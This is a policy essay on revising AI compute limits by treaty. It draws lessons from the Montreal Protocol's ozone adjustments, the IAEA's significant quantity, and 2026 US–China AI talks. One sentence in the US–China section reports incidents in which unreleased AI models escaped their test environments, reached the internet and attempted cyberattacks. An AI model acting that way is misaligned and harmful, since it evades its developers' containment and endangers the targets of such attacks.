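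Aguirre's essay proposes a compute cap without limits on research. He argues that good regulation changes the direction of innovation but not its amount. Under a compute cap, the most profitable direction would be to get more out of each permitted FLOP, and every success would make the cap less restrictive. His proposal therefore depends on lowering the cap soon and often. The MIRI draft depends less on such reductions, but only if its research ban works.

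## Treaty limits that were lowered, and one that was not

No compute treaty exists yet, so nobody can judge these revision procedures by their results, but two older cases offer some evidence. Governments tightened the main limits in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, twice in its first five years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, kept a number from the 1960s even though its spokesman admitted in 1994 that it was too high.

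### How the Montreal Protocol lowers a limit

The protocol first limited CFCs, common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers, because both destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The original limits are in *Article 2*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. It starts by freezing each country's yearly consumption of CFCs at its 1986 level, then requires cuts to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. The last cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A deadlock would therefore have let the limit fall, whereas a deadlock under the MIRI draft brings back the old, looser limit.

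Paragraph 9 of the article lets the parties change the amounts and dates for any chemical already on the treaty's lists. Such a change is called an *adjustment*, and it goes through these steps:

1. Expert panels report on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost.
2. The secretariat sends out any proposed change at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
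3. The parties try to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt the change. Under the 1987 rule, those in favour also had to account for at least half of total consumption.
5. Six months after the UN formally notifies the parties, the change binds all of them, including any that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it.

Under the 1987 voting rule, a few countries that together used more than half of the chemicals could have blocked any cut. The amendment agreed in London (Ozone Secretariat, *Annex II*, 1990) replaced the consumption test with separate majorities among developing countries and among all others. If 100 parties vote and 60 of them are developing countries, a cut needs 67 votes, including at least 31 from the developing countries and 21 from the rest, so no single state can block it.

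Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6*, the parties must reassess the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, and must convene the panels at least a year before each assessment. For the 1990 decisions, the Ozone Secretariat had to send out a combined report at least eight months before the meeting. *Assessment Panels* states that the panel on technology and economics also reports every year on alternatives to the controlled chemicals. Delegates therefore had regular evidence about both the damage a chemical did and whether industry could manage without it.

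### The cuts of 1990 and 1992

In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC consumption by 2000. The new schedule, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1990), replaced the modest cut due in July 1993 with much deeper cuts later. It also committed the parties to a review in 1992 aimed at speeding up the phase-out. In Copenhagen that November, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1992) brought the end date forward to 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential.

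The table gives the permitted consumption of CFCs in developed countries as a percentage of the 1986 level.

| Year | 1987 schedule | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The limits on halons fell even further. The 1987 text only froze halon consumption, the London adjustment required it to end by 2000, and the Copenhagen adjustment moved that deadline to 1994. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the latest in 2018.

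The parties used both procedures at the London meeting, which also shows how much time the adjustment clause saved. The CFC and halon adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months after the meeting, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991). The parties also added new chemicals, including the solvent methyl chloroform, but this required an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The amendment took effect in August 1992, and 65 parties had ratified it by the end of July 1993, according to a 1993 introduction to the treaty text reproduced on the legal website zakonpravo.kz.

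Once a chemical is on the lists, the faster procedure also applies to it. The London Amendment set a 2005 end date for methyl chloroform. In Copenhagen, the parties moved that date to 1996 by adjustment, according to the Global Atmosphere Division's *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993).

### New chemicals and the Kigali Amendment

Manufacturers replaced many of the banned chemicals with HFCs, which don't harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. HFCs were not on the treaty's lists, so the parties had to negotiate an amendment, which they adopted in Kigali in October 2016. The Ozone Secretariat's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* gives each group of countries its own schedule of cuts, measured against its own baseline.

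| Countries | Baseline years for HFCs | Freeze | First cut | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | None | 10% in 2019 | 15% of baseline from 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2020–2022 | 2024 | 10% in 2029 | 20% from 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | 2028 | 10% in 2032 | 15% from 2047 |

The baselines also include a share of each country's earlier use of HCFCs, an older group of chemicals. Since the baseline years for developing countries came after the deal, a country that used more HFCs in those years got a higher limit. A holdings cap set as a share of the chips each state owns in some future year would give states the same incentive to raise their baselines.

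Kigali binds only the countries that have ratified it. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had done so, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports, and Iran, Iraq and Qatar were among the 22 that had not. That level of participation took ten years to reach. The parties can tighten the HFC schedules by adjustment, but only for countries that have accepted those schedules. World consumption and production of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

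### The IAEA's significant quantity

IAEA inspectors check that states don't divert material from power stations and fuel factories to weapons. They aim to detect, in good time, the diversion of a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The agency sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, citing a 1967 UN document. Owning more than this is legal. Inspectors use the number to decide how large a discrepancy in a plant's accounts to treat as serious, and how often they need to visit small stocks.

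Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, asked the agency to cut the figures about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. They worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that opposed commercial use of plutonium. They argued that the agency assumed an unskilled designer, although much of the knowledge needed had been public for years. The 8 kg figure for plutonium also includes an allowance for material lost in manufacturing, much of which a bomb-maker can recover. They also thought the number should be well below one bomb's worth, because a state could divert a little from each of several sites. American regulators already applied their strictest protection rules to 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235.

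Other specialists disagreed more about how far to lower the standard than about whether to lower it. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it should fall to 4 kg of plutonium or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led nuclear weapons design at Los Alamos, objected that experts could manage with less material but terrorists might not, and that announcing a lower standard would be a mistake.

Cochran and Paine illustrate the cost with a simplified factory that processes 700 kg of plutonium a year. About 15 kg a year gets stuck in the machinery, and instruments can measure this residue only to within 10%, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. For a significant quantity of q kilograms, the uncertainty reaches the limit after

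q ÷ (0.1 × 15) years

At 8 kg this takes a little over five years, and at 1 kg it takes eight months. Inspectors would then have to ask the factory to shut down and clean out its equipment. Cutting the number from 8 kg to 1 kg would therefore mean eight times as many shutdowns, unless the factory installed much better instruments.

The report reprints the agency's reply of September 1994, in which Deputy Director General Bruno Pellaud said that repeated reviews of the mass and type of material, the availability of weapons technology, and the cost of inspections had found too little reason to change the figures. He added that inspectors have some chance of noticing a loss of less than 8 kg. The agency was studying the effects of different values as part of a wider reform of its inspections.

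David Kyd, the agency's spokesman, told the *Wall Street Journal* more bluntly that the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high, but "we are in the hands of our member states". He said the 121 members preferred the higher figures partly because of cost. Inspections cost $68 million a year, and he thought this could easily double. The agency had about 200 inspectors for some 1,000 sites.

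The nuclear industry also objected. An executive at the American branch of British Nuclear Fuels said companies would have to refit factories, trucks, planes and trains to measure smaller amounts. She suspected that the real aim was to close the plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, in which Japan, Russia and several European countries had invested heavily. She also pointed out that nobody had ever diverted material from an inspected site. That is weak evidence that the higher figure did no harm, because inspectors might not notice a small diversion.

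Arms control specialists were still criticising the same numbers in 2012. The term "significant quantity" had long meant both the amount of material a bomb needs and the amount of missing material the agency had the resources to look for. Cochran and Paine complained that journalists and officials used it in the first sense. They thought this was why the CIA estimated that North Korea's 8 to 9 kg of plutonium was enough for only one or two bombs, when a skilled designer might have made five or more.

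### Why only the ozone limits fell

Legal difficulty doesn't explain why the ozone limits were lowered and the nuclear figure was not. The ozone limits are part of a treaty, while the nuclear inspection agreements refer to "significant quantities" without giving a number, so the agency could have changed the figure without ratification. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain it either, since the agency admitted that the figure was too high.

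One difference is that CFC makers could sell something else. The expert panels tracked the alternatives, the parties gave extra time where no substitute existed, and a refrigerator company could meet a lower limit by changing the gas. A plutonium factory could meet a stricter inspection standard only by measuring better or stopping more often, and neither gave it anything new to sell.

The London Amendment to the ozone treaty let developing countries with low consumption delay every cut by ten years and created a fund to cover "all agreed incremental costs" of their compliance. If the money didn't arrive, one of these countries could report that it was unable to comply, and the treaty's penalties procedure would pause until the parties had discussed the case. In 1990, treaty members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and in 1993 they stopped selling CFCs to them.

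Total cost probably did not prevent a lower significant quantity. Kyd's estimate implies about $68 million a year in extra inspection costs in 1994 prices, though this leaves out what the factories would have spent. The ozone fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, or more than $320 million a year, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The difference was that the states paying for inspections also chose the standard, and several of them owned the plants that a lower number would have disrupted, with nobody offering to compensate them.

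Ozone diplomats also had to consider at fixed times whether to change their limits, using a published report. The agency reviewed the significant quantity too, but each review could leave it unchanged, and no meeting had to vote on it in public. Computer exporters had pressed for reviews of the American limits because they wanted them raised, but no comparable industry wanted the significant quantity lowered.

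Measurement helped the ozone treaty as well, because scientists can sample the air without anyone's permission. KT Press describes a gap between the emissions of the chemical HFC-23 that countries report and the amount that atmospheric monitoring suggests. The minimum amount of material needed for a bomb, by contrast, was a military secret, so Thomas Cochran had to rely on his own calculations, government documents and conversations with weapons experts who would not be named.

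### Where the comparison with compute fails

A better replacement for CFCs makes the ozone limit easier to obey without weakening it. But in AI, the usual substitute for compute is a better algorithm, so a company that responds to a compute cap by switching to a substitute, as refrigerator makers did, makes the cap less effective.

The damage done by a kilogram of a given CFC also stays about the same from year to year. The protocol assigns each chemical an ozone-depleting potential and calculates consumption by multiplying the chemical's weight by this number. The parties can correct the numbers by adjustment as the science improves. The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit measured in effective compute. But researchers have no agreed measure of algorithmic efficiency, whereas chemists can derive an ozone-depleting potential from laboratory measurements.

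Speed is a bigger problem. About 16 months passed between the deadline for the combined report and the day the London cuts took legal effect. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than 4x at a rate of 3x a year, and more than 20x at 10x a year. Four years between assessments would allow a fall of 81x at the slower rate. A compute treaty that borrowed the adjustment clause would need much shorter deadlines, or a schedule that kept lowering the limit between meetings. The protocol's own schedules did this, and Copenhagen changed the pace of cuts that were already due.

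Limits on ozone-depleting chemicals could also stop at zero. Once the parties had ended CFC consumption, they only had to enforce the ban and settle the exceptions. A compute limit of zero would end the ordinary use of chips, and there is no known limit low enough that further algorithmic progress would stop mattering.

The significant quantity is a closer comparison for a monitored data centre, where inspectors would also have to explain small gaps in very large totals. Suppose they could account for 99% of a year's work by 100,000 H100s. The remaining 1% would equal about 88 hours of work by all the chips, enough for 31 runs at the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. If the threshold were cut threefold in each of two years, it would be enough for about 280. Each cut would require inspectors to measure more accurately, and the cost of doing so gave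 the IAEA's members a reason not to lower the significant quantity.

The nuclear figure also went out of date much more slowly than a compute limit would. Cochran and Paine argued that it was off by a factor of eight, when it was more than 25 years old. Algorithmic progress would make a compute limit wrong by that much in under two years at 3x a year, and in 11 months at 10x.

Secrecy could cause problems in both fields. To justify a lower compute limit, officials may have to show how little compute a dangerous capability now takes, and others would learn from this that the capability is within reach. An IAEA-style limit set by experts behind closed doors would avoid this, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was based on the danger or on the inspection budget.

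## How states could agree to lower a limit: the US–China talks of 2026

Any compute treaty would need the agreement of the United States and China, which set up a dialogue on AI risk in September 2026. Compute limits are not on its published agenda. By late November the two governments had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but their published outcomes do not mention limits on training runs, clusters or chip holdings.

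### What the two governments have agreed

In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) links these calls to incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. Supporters call the idea *pacing*. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht distinguishes it from a pause because a government that paces AI chooses how fast development goes, and can speed it up again when it is comfortable with the risks. He adds that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice or how to enforce it.

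Dario Amodei of Anthropic made his call in an essay that also asked governments to withhold advanced chips from China and keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. President Trump attacked him for wanting to slow down. China would also have little reason to accept the essay's terms, which would preserve the American lead.

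China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that American and Chinese officials were already discussing AI during trade talks. Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and each government published a list of results. The White House list, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls the planned talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two lists otherwise match closely. Officials will exchange views on risks and benefits, starting in November, and the governments will open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

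Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, has given the most detail. According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, he said the talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. On 10 November he added that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese officials have been more general. A foreign ministry spokesman wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, and Xi has stressed that AI must remain under human control.

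Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision an AI makes. Trump announced "joint guardrails" and told a reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that the White House did not answer a request for details. A fourth meeting of the year is due at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

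The two governments' dispute over compute is about who may buy chips. Before the September summit, China's clearest request was for looser American export controls, while Washington wanted to discuss cyberattacks and Chinese firms that train models on the outputs of American models, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls. The new rule covers data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies and requires licences for chip exports to five more countries, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

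The plan to compare testing methods is the part of the dialogue most relevant to a compute limit, because states that wanted to lower the limit by formula, or tie it to a reference model, would first have to agree on how to test models. But Bessent spoke of exchanging practices, which is much less than agreeing on a common test or sharing its results.

### Why a state would hide its best methods

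If the two governments did negotiate a run threshold, they would have to agree on how far to lower it and when. Their interests would differ, because a state's best lawful model depends on both the threshold and the efficiency of its methods. With a threshold of T FLOP and methods e times as efficient as the public ones, a state's largest lawful run is worth

e × T

in FLOP at public efficiency. Cutting T threefold cuts this figure threefold for every state. In that sense, all states lose equally. But a state with better methods loses access to fewer of the capabilities that its rival could train before the cut.

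Suppose the threshold is 10^24 FLOP and state A's secret methods are three times as efficient as the public methods that state B uses. Training a model with a given capability takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP with B's methods and 2.7 × 10^23 with A's. If the two states lower the threshold to 3.3 × 10^23, only A can still train such a model without exceeding it.

The advantage lasts only while A's methods stay secret. If the threshold is lowered as measured efficiency rises, A would trigger a cut by revealing what it can do. The table compares A's choices and shows each state's largest lawful run, measured by the FLOP it would take at public efficiency.

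| What A does | Threshold | A's largest run is worth | B's largest run is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides its methods | 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Proves the efficiency gain but hides the methods | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| Reveals the methods to B | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^24 |

A does best by hiding everything. If it reveals the methods, it loses its whole lead, and B can train as capable a model as before. If A proves only the size of the gain, it gives up some capability but keeps its lead. That requires inspectors who can run A's code, measure the result and tell B only the number. MIRI's draft treaty rules this out by requiring the technical body to pass everything to both governments unfiltered. With only a number, B would have to trust the inspectors without seeing the evidence, which may be why the drafters chose full disclosure.

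Hiding efficiency gains hurts A if B suspects it. B could demand a threshold low enough to allow for the best secret methods A might plausibly have. If B thought A's methods might be ten times as efficient when they were really three times as efficient, B would ask for a threshold of 10^23, which is lower than if A had proved the true figure. A would then gain from a credible audit, because without one B has no reason to believe A's claim that its gains are modest.

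The United States is probably A, but the size of its advantage is unclear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American models, publications and other sources. If Chinese methods are also six to seven months behind, American methods are 1.7 to 1.9 times as efficient when efficiency improves 3x a year, and 3.2 to 3.8 times as efficient when it improves 10x a year. The lag in methods could be shorter, because having fewer chips also holds Chinese models back, or longer, if Chinese developers have made up for worse methods in other ways.

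### Giving up chips that are already paid for

A state with many chips has a different objection, which is that lowering a holdings cap would force it to give up chips. If a run threshold were lowered instead, the chips' owners could still use them to run models for customers or train smaller models. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a state with 3 million H100-equivalents that had to cut its stock to a third would lose chips that cost more than $60 billion. If the cap were keeping up with efficiency gains of 3x a year, the state would have to cut its stock to a third again a year later.

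Owners could reduce the loss by giving up their oldest chips first and not replacing chips that wear out. But if chips lasted five years, normal retirement would remove only about 20% of the stock each year, compared with the 67% that a threefold cut requires. A holdings cap can therefore keep pace with fast algorithmic progress only if governments make companies write off hardware they still want to use. That would be hard to reconcile with Trump's condition that regulation must not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He might also object to a falling run threshold, because investors have paid for chips partly in the hope of training larger models on them.

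The formula for the cap would also determine how the cuts are divided between the states. Suppose one state has 3 million H100-equivalents and the other 500,000, and both face the same cap, which starts at 3 million and falls threefold each year. The cap would take about 20 months to reach 500,000, and until then only the larger holder would have to give up chips. The smaller holder could keep buying for a while. If each state instead had to cut its own stock by two-thirds each year, the ratio would stay at six to one throughout the treaty.

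Goldstein and Salib think China would reject this kind of arrangement because, they argue, it won't sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A run threshold suits China better in this respect, because both states can train models of the same size however many chips they own. The American lead would then depend on better methods and the ability to do more runs.

### What happens when they disagree

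Each cut would need a procedure that settles what happens if the states can't agree. Under MIRI's draft, a veto leaves the old limit in force. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the last scheduled cut would take effect unless the parties decided otherwise.

The difference matters more for compute than it did for CFCs, because an unchanged compute limit still becomes looser. With g for the yearly efficiency gain and a for the scheduled yearly cut, a limit that started at T permits, after t years, a run worth

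- T × g^t, if disagreement leaves the limit where it is
- T × (g ÷ a)^t, if disagreement lets the scheduled cuts go ahead

in FLOP at the efficiency of the first day. The outcome also depends on who can suspend a scheduled cut. The table shows what happens if a threshold starts at 10^24 FLOP, efficiency improves 3x a year, and two states disagree about every threefold cut.

| Rule | Limit after three years | What that limit permits, at first-day efficiency |
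|---|---|---|
| Both states must approve each cut | 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Cuts are automatic, but either state can suspend them | 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Cuts are automatic unless both states vote to suspend them | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^24 |

Making cuts automatic protects the limit only if neither state can suspend a cut alone. Otherwise, each state could still veto any cut. The cluster cap would also have to fall in step with the limit.

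Over time, the rule also determines whose view prevails. Suppose a cautious state wants to hold permitted capability at its initial level, while a permissive state would accept thirty times as much effective compute. Under a veto, the permissive state blocks every cut for a little over three years, until efficiency gains have made the limit looser than even it wants. It then approves only enough cuts to return to the level it prefers, so the limit settles thirty times looser than the cautious state wanted.

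If cuts to the limit happen automatically unless both states agree to suspend them, the cautious state has the advantage. A schedule that cuts too slowly is harder to fix than one that cuts too fast. Both states will agree to suspend cuts that make the limit stricter than either wants, but the permissive state has no reason to approve faster cuts. Drafters who use automatic cuts should therefore choose a schedule at the fast end of the estimates. If they assume that algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year and it actually grows 6x, the limit becomes twice as loose each year, and the permissive state can wait almost five years before it wants a tighter one.

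The strongest objection to automatic cuts is that a permissive state that can't vote them down may withdraw from the treaty or cheat, and will be more tempted to do so each year. Such a state is also less likely to sign. A state that doubts its rival will comply has good reason to refuse too, because the cuts would constrain only the states that obey them.

A compromise would let one state delay each cut once, for six months, without the other's consent. The limit would then be at most six months late, which would leave it up to 1.7x too loose if efficiency improves 3x a year, or up to 3.2x if it improves 10x a year. A state that used its delay would have to explain why, and the two governments would have time to look for a deal.

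### Which default each state would prefer

A state with many chips would want a veto over cuts to a holdings cap, because deadlock would let it keep its hardware. A state with fewer chips would prefer automatic cuts to a common cap, at least until the cap reached its own stock. In the example above, that would take about 20 months, after which both states would want the cuts to stop. The smaller state might want them to stop sooner if it were building a chip industry and expected to own many more chips.

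The rate at which each state's methods improve matters more for a run threshold. If the schedule cuts the threshold 3x a year, a state whose methods improve 4x a year can train a slightly more capable model each year, while a state whose methods improve only 2x loses a third of its permitted effective compute. The slower state would therefore prefer a veto, unless the treaty gave it access to the faster state's methods.

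The faster state has another reason to prefer a dated schedule: the next cut can be made without anyone measuring its methods. A formula based on the best known methods would require it to reveal them to inspectors or hide them. Its rival would prefer the formula, since inspection might lead to a stricter limit on the faster state and also give the rival useful information. The two states could therefore both favour automatic lowering and still disagree about who sets the size of the cuts.

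Given these incentives, and with more chips and probably better methods, the United States would want to be able to block cuts to holdings, but it could accept a dated schedule for run sizes with less harm to its lead. Its officials have said nothing that suggests they would accept either cuts or a schedule. Bessent told an interviewer that "we must stay ahead", and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". A government with these views would probably insist on a veto over every limit.

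A common run threshold could benefit China by removing the US advantage of owning more chips. China would also have less to lose than the US from a falling cap on chip holdings, if both faced the same cap. But China has asked for more chips, not caps on them, and a government trying to catch up may not want any limit that freezes its plans. A state that feared dangerous AI more than it feared its rival would favour automatic cuts whatever its stock of chips, but neither government has publicly expressed this view.

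### Offers and threats

The default also determines which state has to make concessions. If either state can veto a cut, the cautious state must offer something to get one approved, but if the limit falls automatically, the permissive state must offer something to get a cut suspended.

MIRI's draft exempts existing models, so companies keep the revenue from them and users don't have to give anything up. But the exemption most benefits the state that already has the best models. If the threshold falls as fast as efficiency improves, the other state can never train models as good, whereas under a fixed threshold it would eventually catch up. So the better the limit works, the more reason the state that is behind has to ask for something in return for the exemption.

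The leader could offer the follower access to its models. The follower would get some of the economic benefit, but it could also more easily train smaller models on their outputs, which American officials and developers already accuse Chinese firms of doing. An agreement that included access would therefore need a broad counting rule like Aguirre's, which adds the original model's compute to the smaller model's.

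A joint laboratory would go further. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that the race for AI supremacy is misguided and that both countries would do better by jointly backing the world's best AI lab. If large training runs could happen only there, neither government would need to guess how efficient the lab's methods were, which would remove much of the problem of hidden methods. But companies in both countries would have to hand their best methods to a lab that the rival country also controls, which is what state A in the earlier example had most reason to avoid.

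Looser export controls would appeal more directly to China. The United States would give up less by loosening them if a run threshold were in place, since extra chips would no longer permit larger lawful runs. But the extra chips would make it easier to break the treaty later. Tech Trenches cites a Reuters report that by May, American officials had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200s each, but none had shipped. If ten firms bought the maximum, they would have 750,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100. Together, the chips could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 16 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

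In their October 2026 article, Goldstein and Salib emphasize threats more. They argue that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. A threat can help with the problem of the default by making continued disagreement worse for a state that would otherwise benefit from it. It works only if China believes that Washington would carry it out without a deal and drop it once China signed.

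Both conditions are doubtful. GZERO Media notes that China retaliated effectively against last year's American tariffs and that Trump backed down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by NDTV, points out that China can restrict exports of rare earths and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. Washington also tightened its chip controls in November without asking for a compute limit in return, so it has already used some of the pressure it could have bargained with. A promise to relax the controls would be hard to trust when Congress may soon add more.

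The threat has also lost force in one part of the chip market. Bessent said that Chinese firms had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced chip they could buy with a licence, while China tried to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Beijing has told its firms not to buy the H200, so threatening to withhold it achieves little. Restrictions on rented computing and advanced memory would hurt more, because Chinese developers still depend on foreign supplies of both. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in chips, which would give the threat more time to work.

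### Doubts that any limit will come

The evidence so far favours the sceptics. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* described the September summit as short on breakthroughs. Two months later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported a suggestion by George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group that the two governments might prefer to show results in easier areas such as farm trade. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", but a limit on capability would directly affect that competition.

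Governments could become more willing to slow AI. The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds that they shouldn't be counted out either. Leicht thinks governments will try some form of pacing soon, because progress is so fast and harmful incidents keep happening. He worries that they will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has worked out a good one by then. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), by a blogger called josefely, likewise imagines a slowdown that begins after a warning shot. The post also cites a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but this doesn't show whether they would support lower compute limits or what they would give up for them.

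ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without a treaty and probably keep its lead, partly because each step in capability takes several times more compute, so losing a large share of compute sets developers back less than it seems. A rough calculation supports this for a single cut. If the largest runs grow 4x a year and methods become 3x more efficient, effective compute grows 12x a year, and halving American training compute would set developers back by about three months, half of the estimated lead. Cutting it by three-quarters would set them back nearly seven months, about the whole lead.

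A limit that keeps falling is much harder for one country to adopt alone. If Washington lowered its limit on training runs as fast as methods improved, the best new American models would stop getting better, and Chinese developers who kept their present pace would catch up in six or seven months. They might take longer, since they rely heavily on following American progress, according to ChinaTalk. But unless China also stopped, they would eventually pass the American level. The United States could delay releases or slow its companies for a while without China's consent, but it could not hold the world's most advanced AI at a fixed level.
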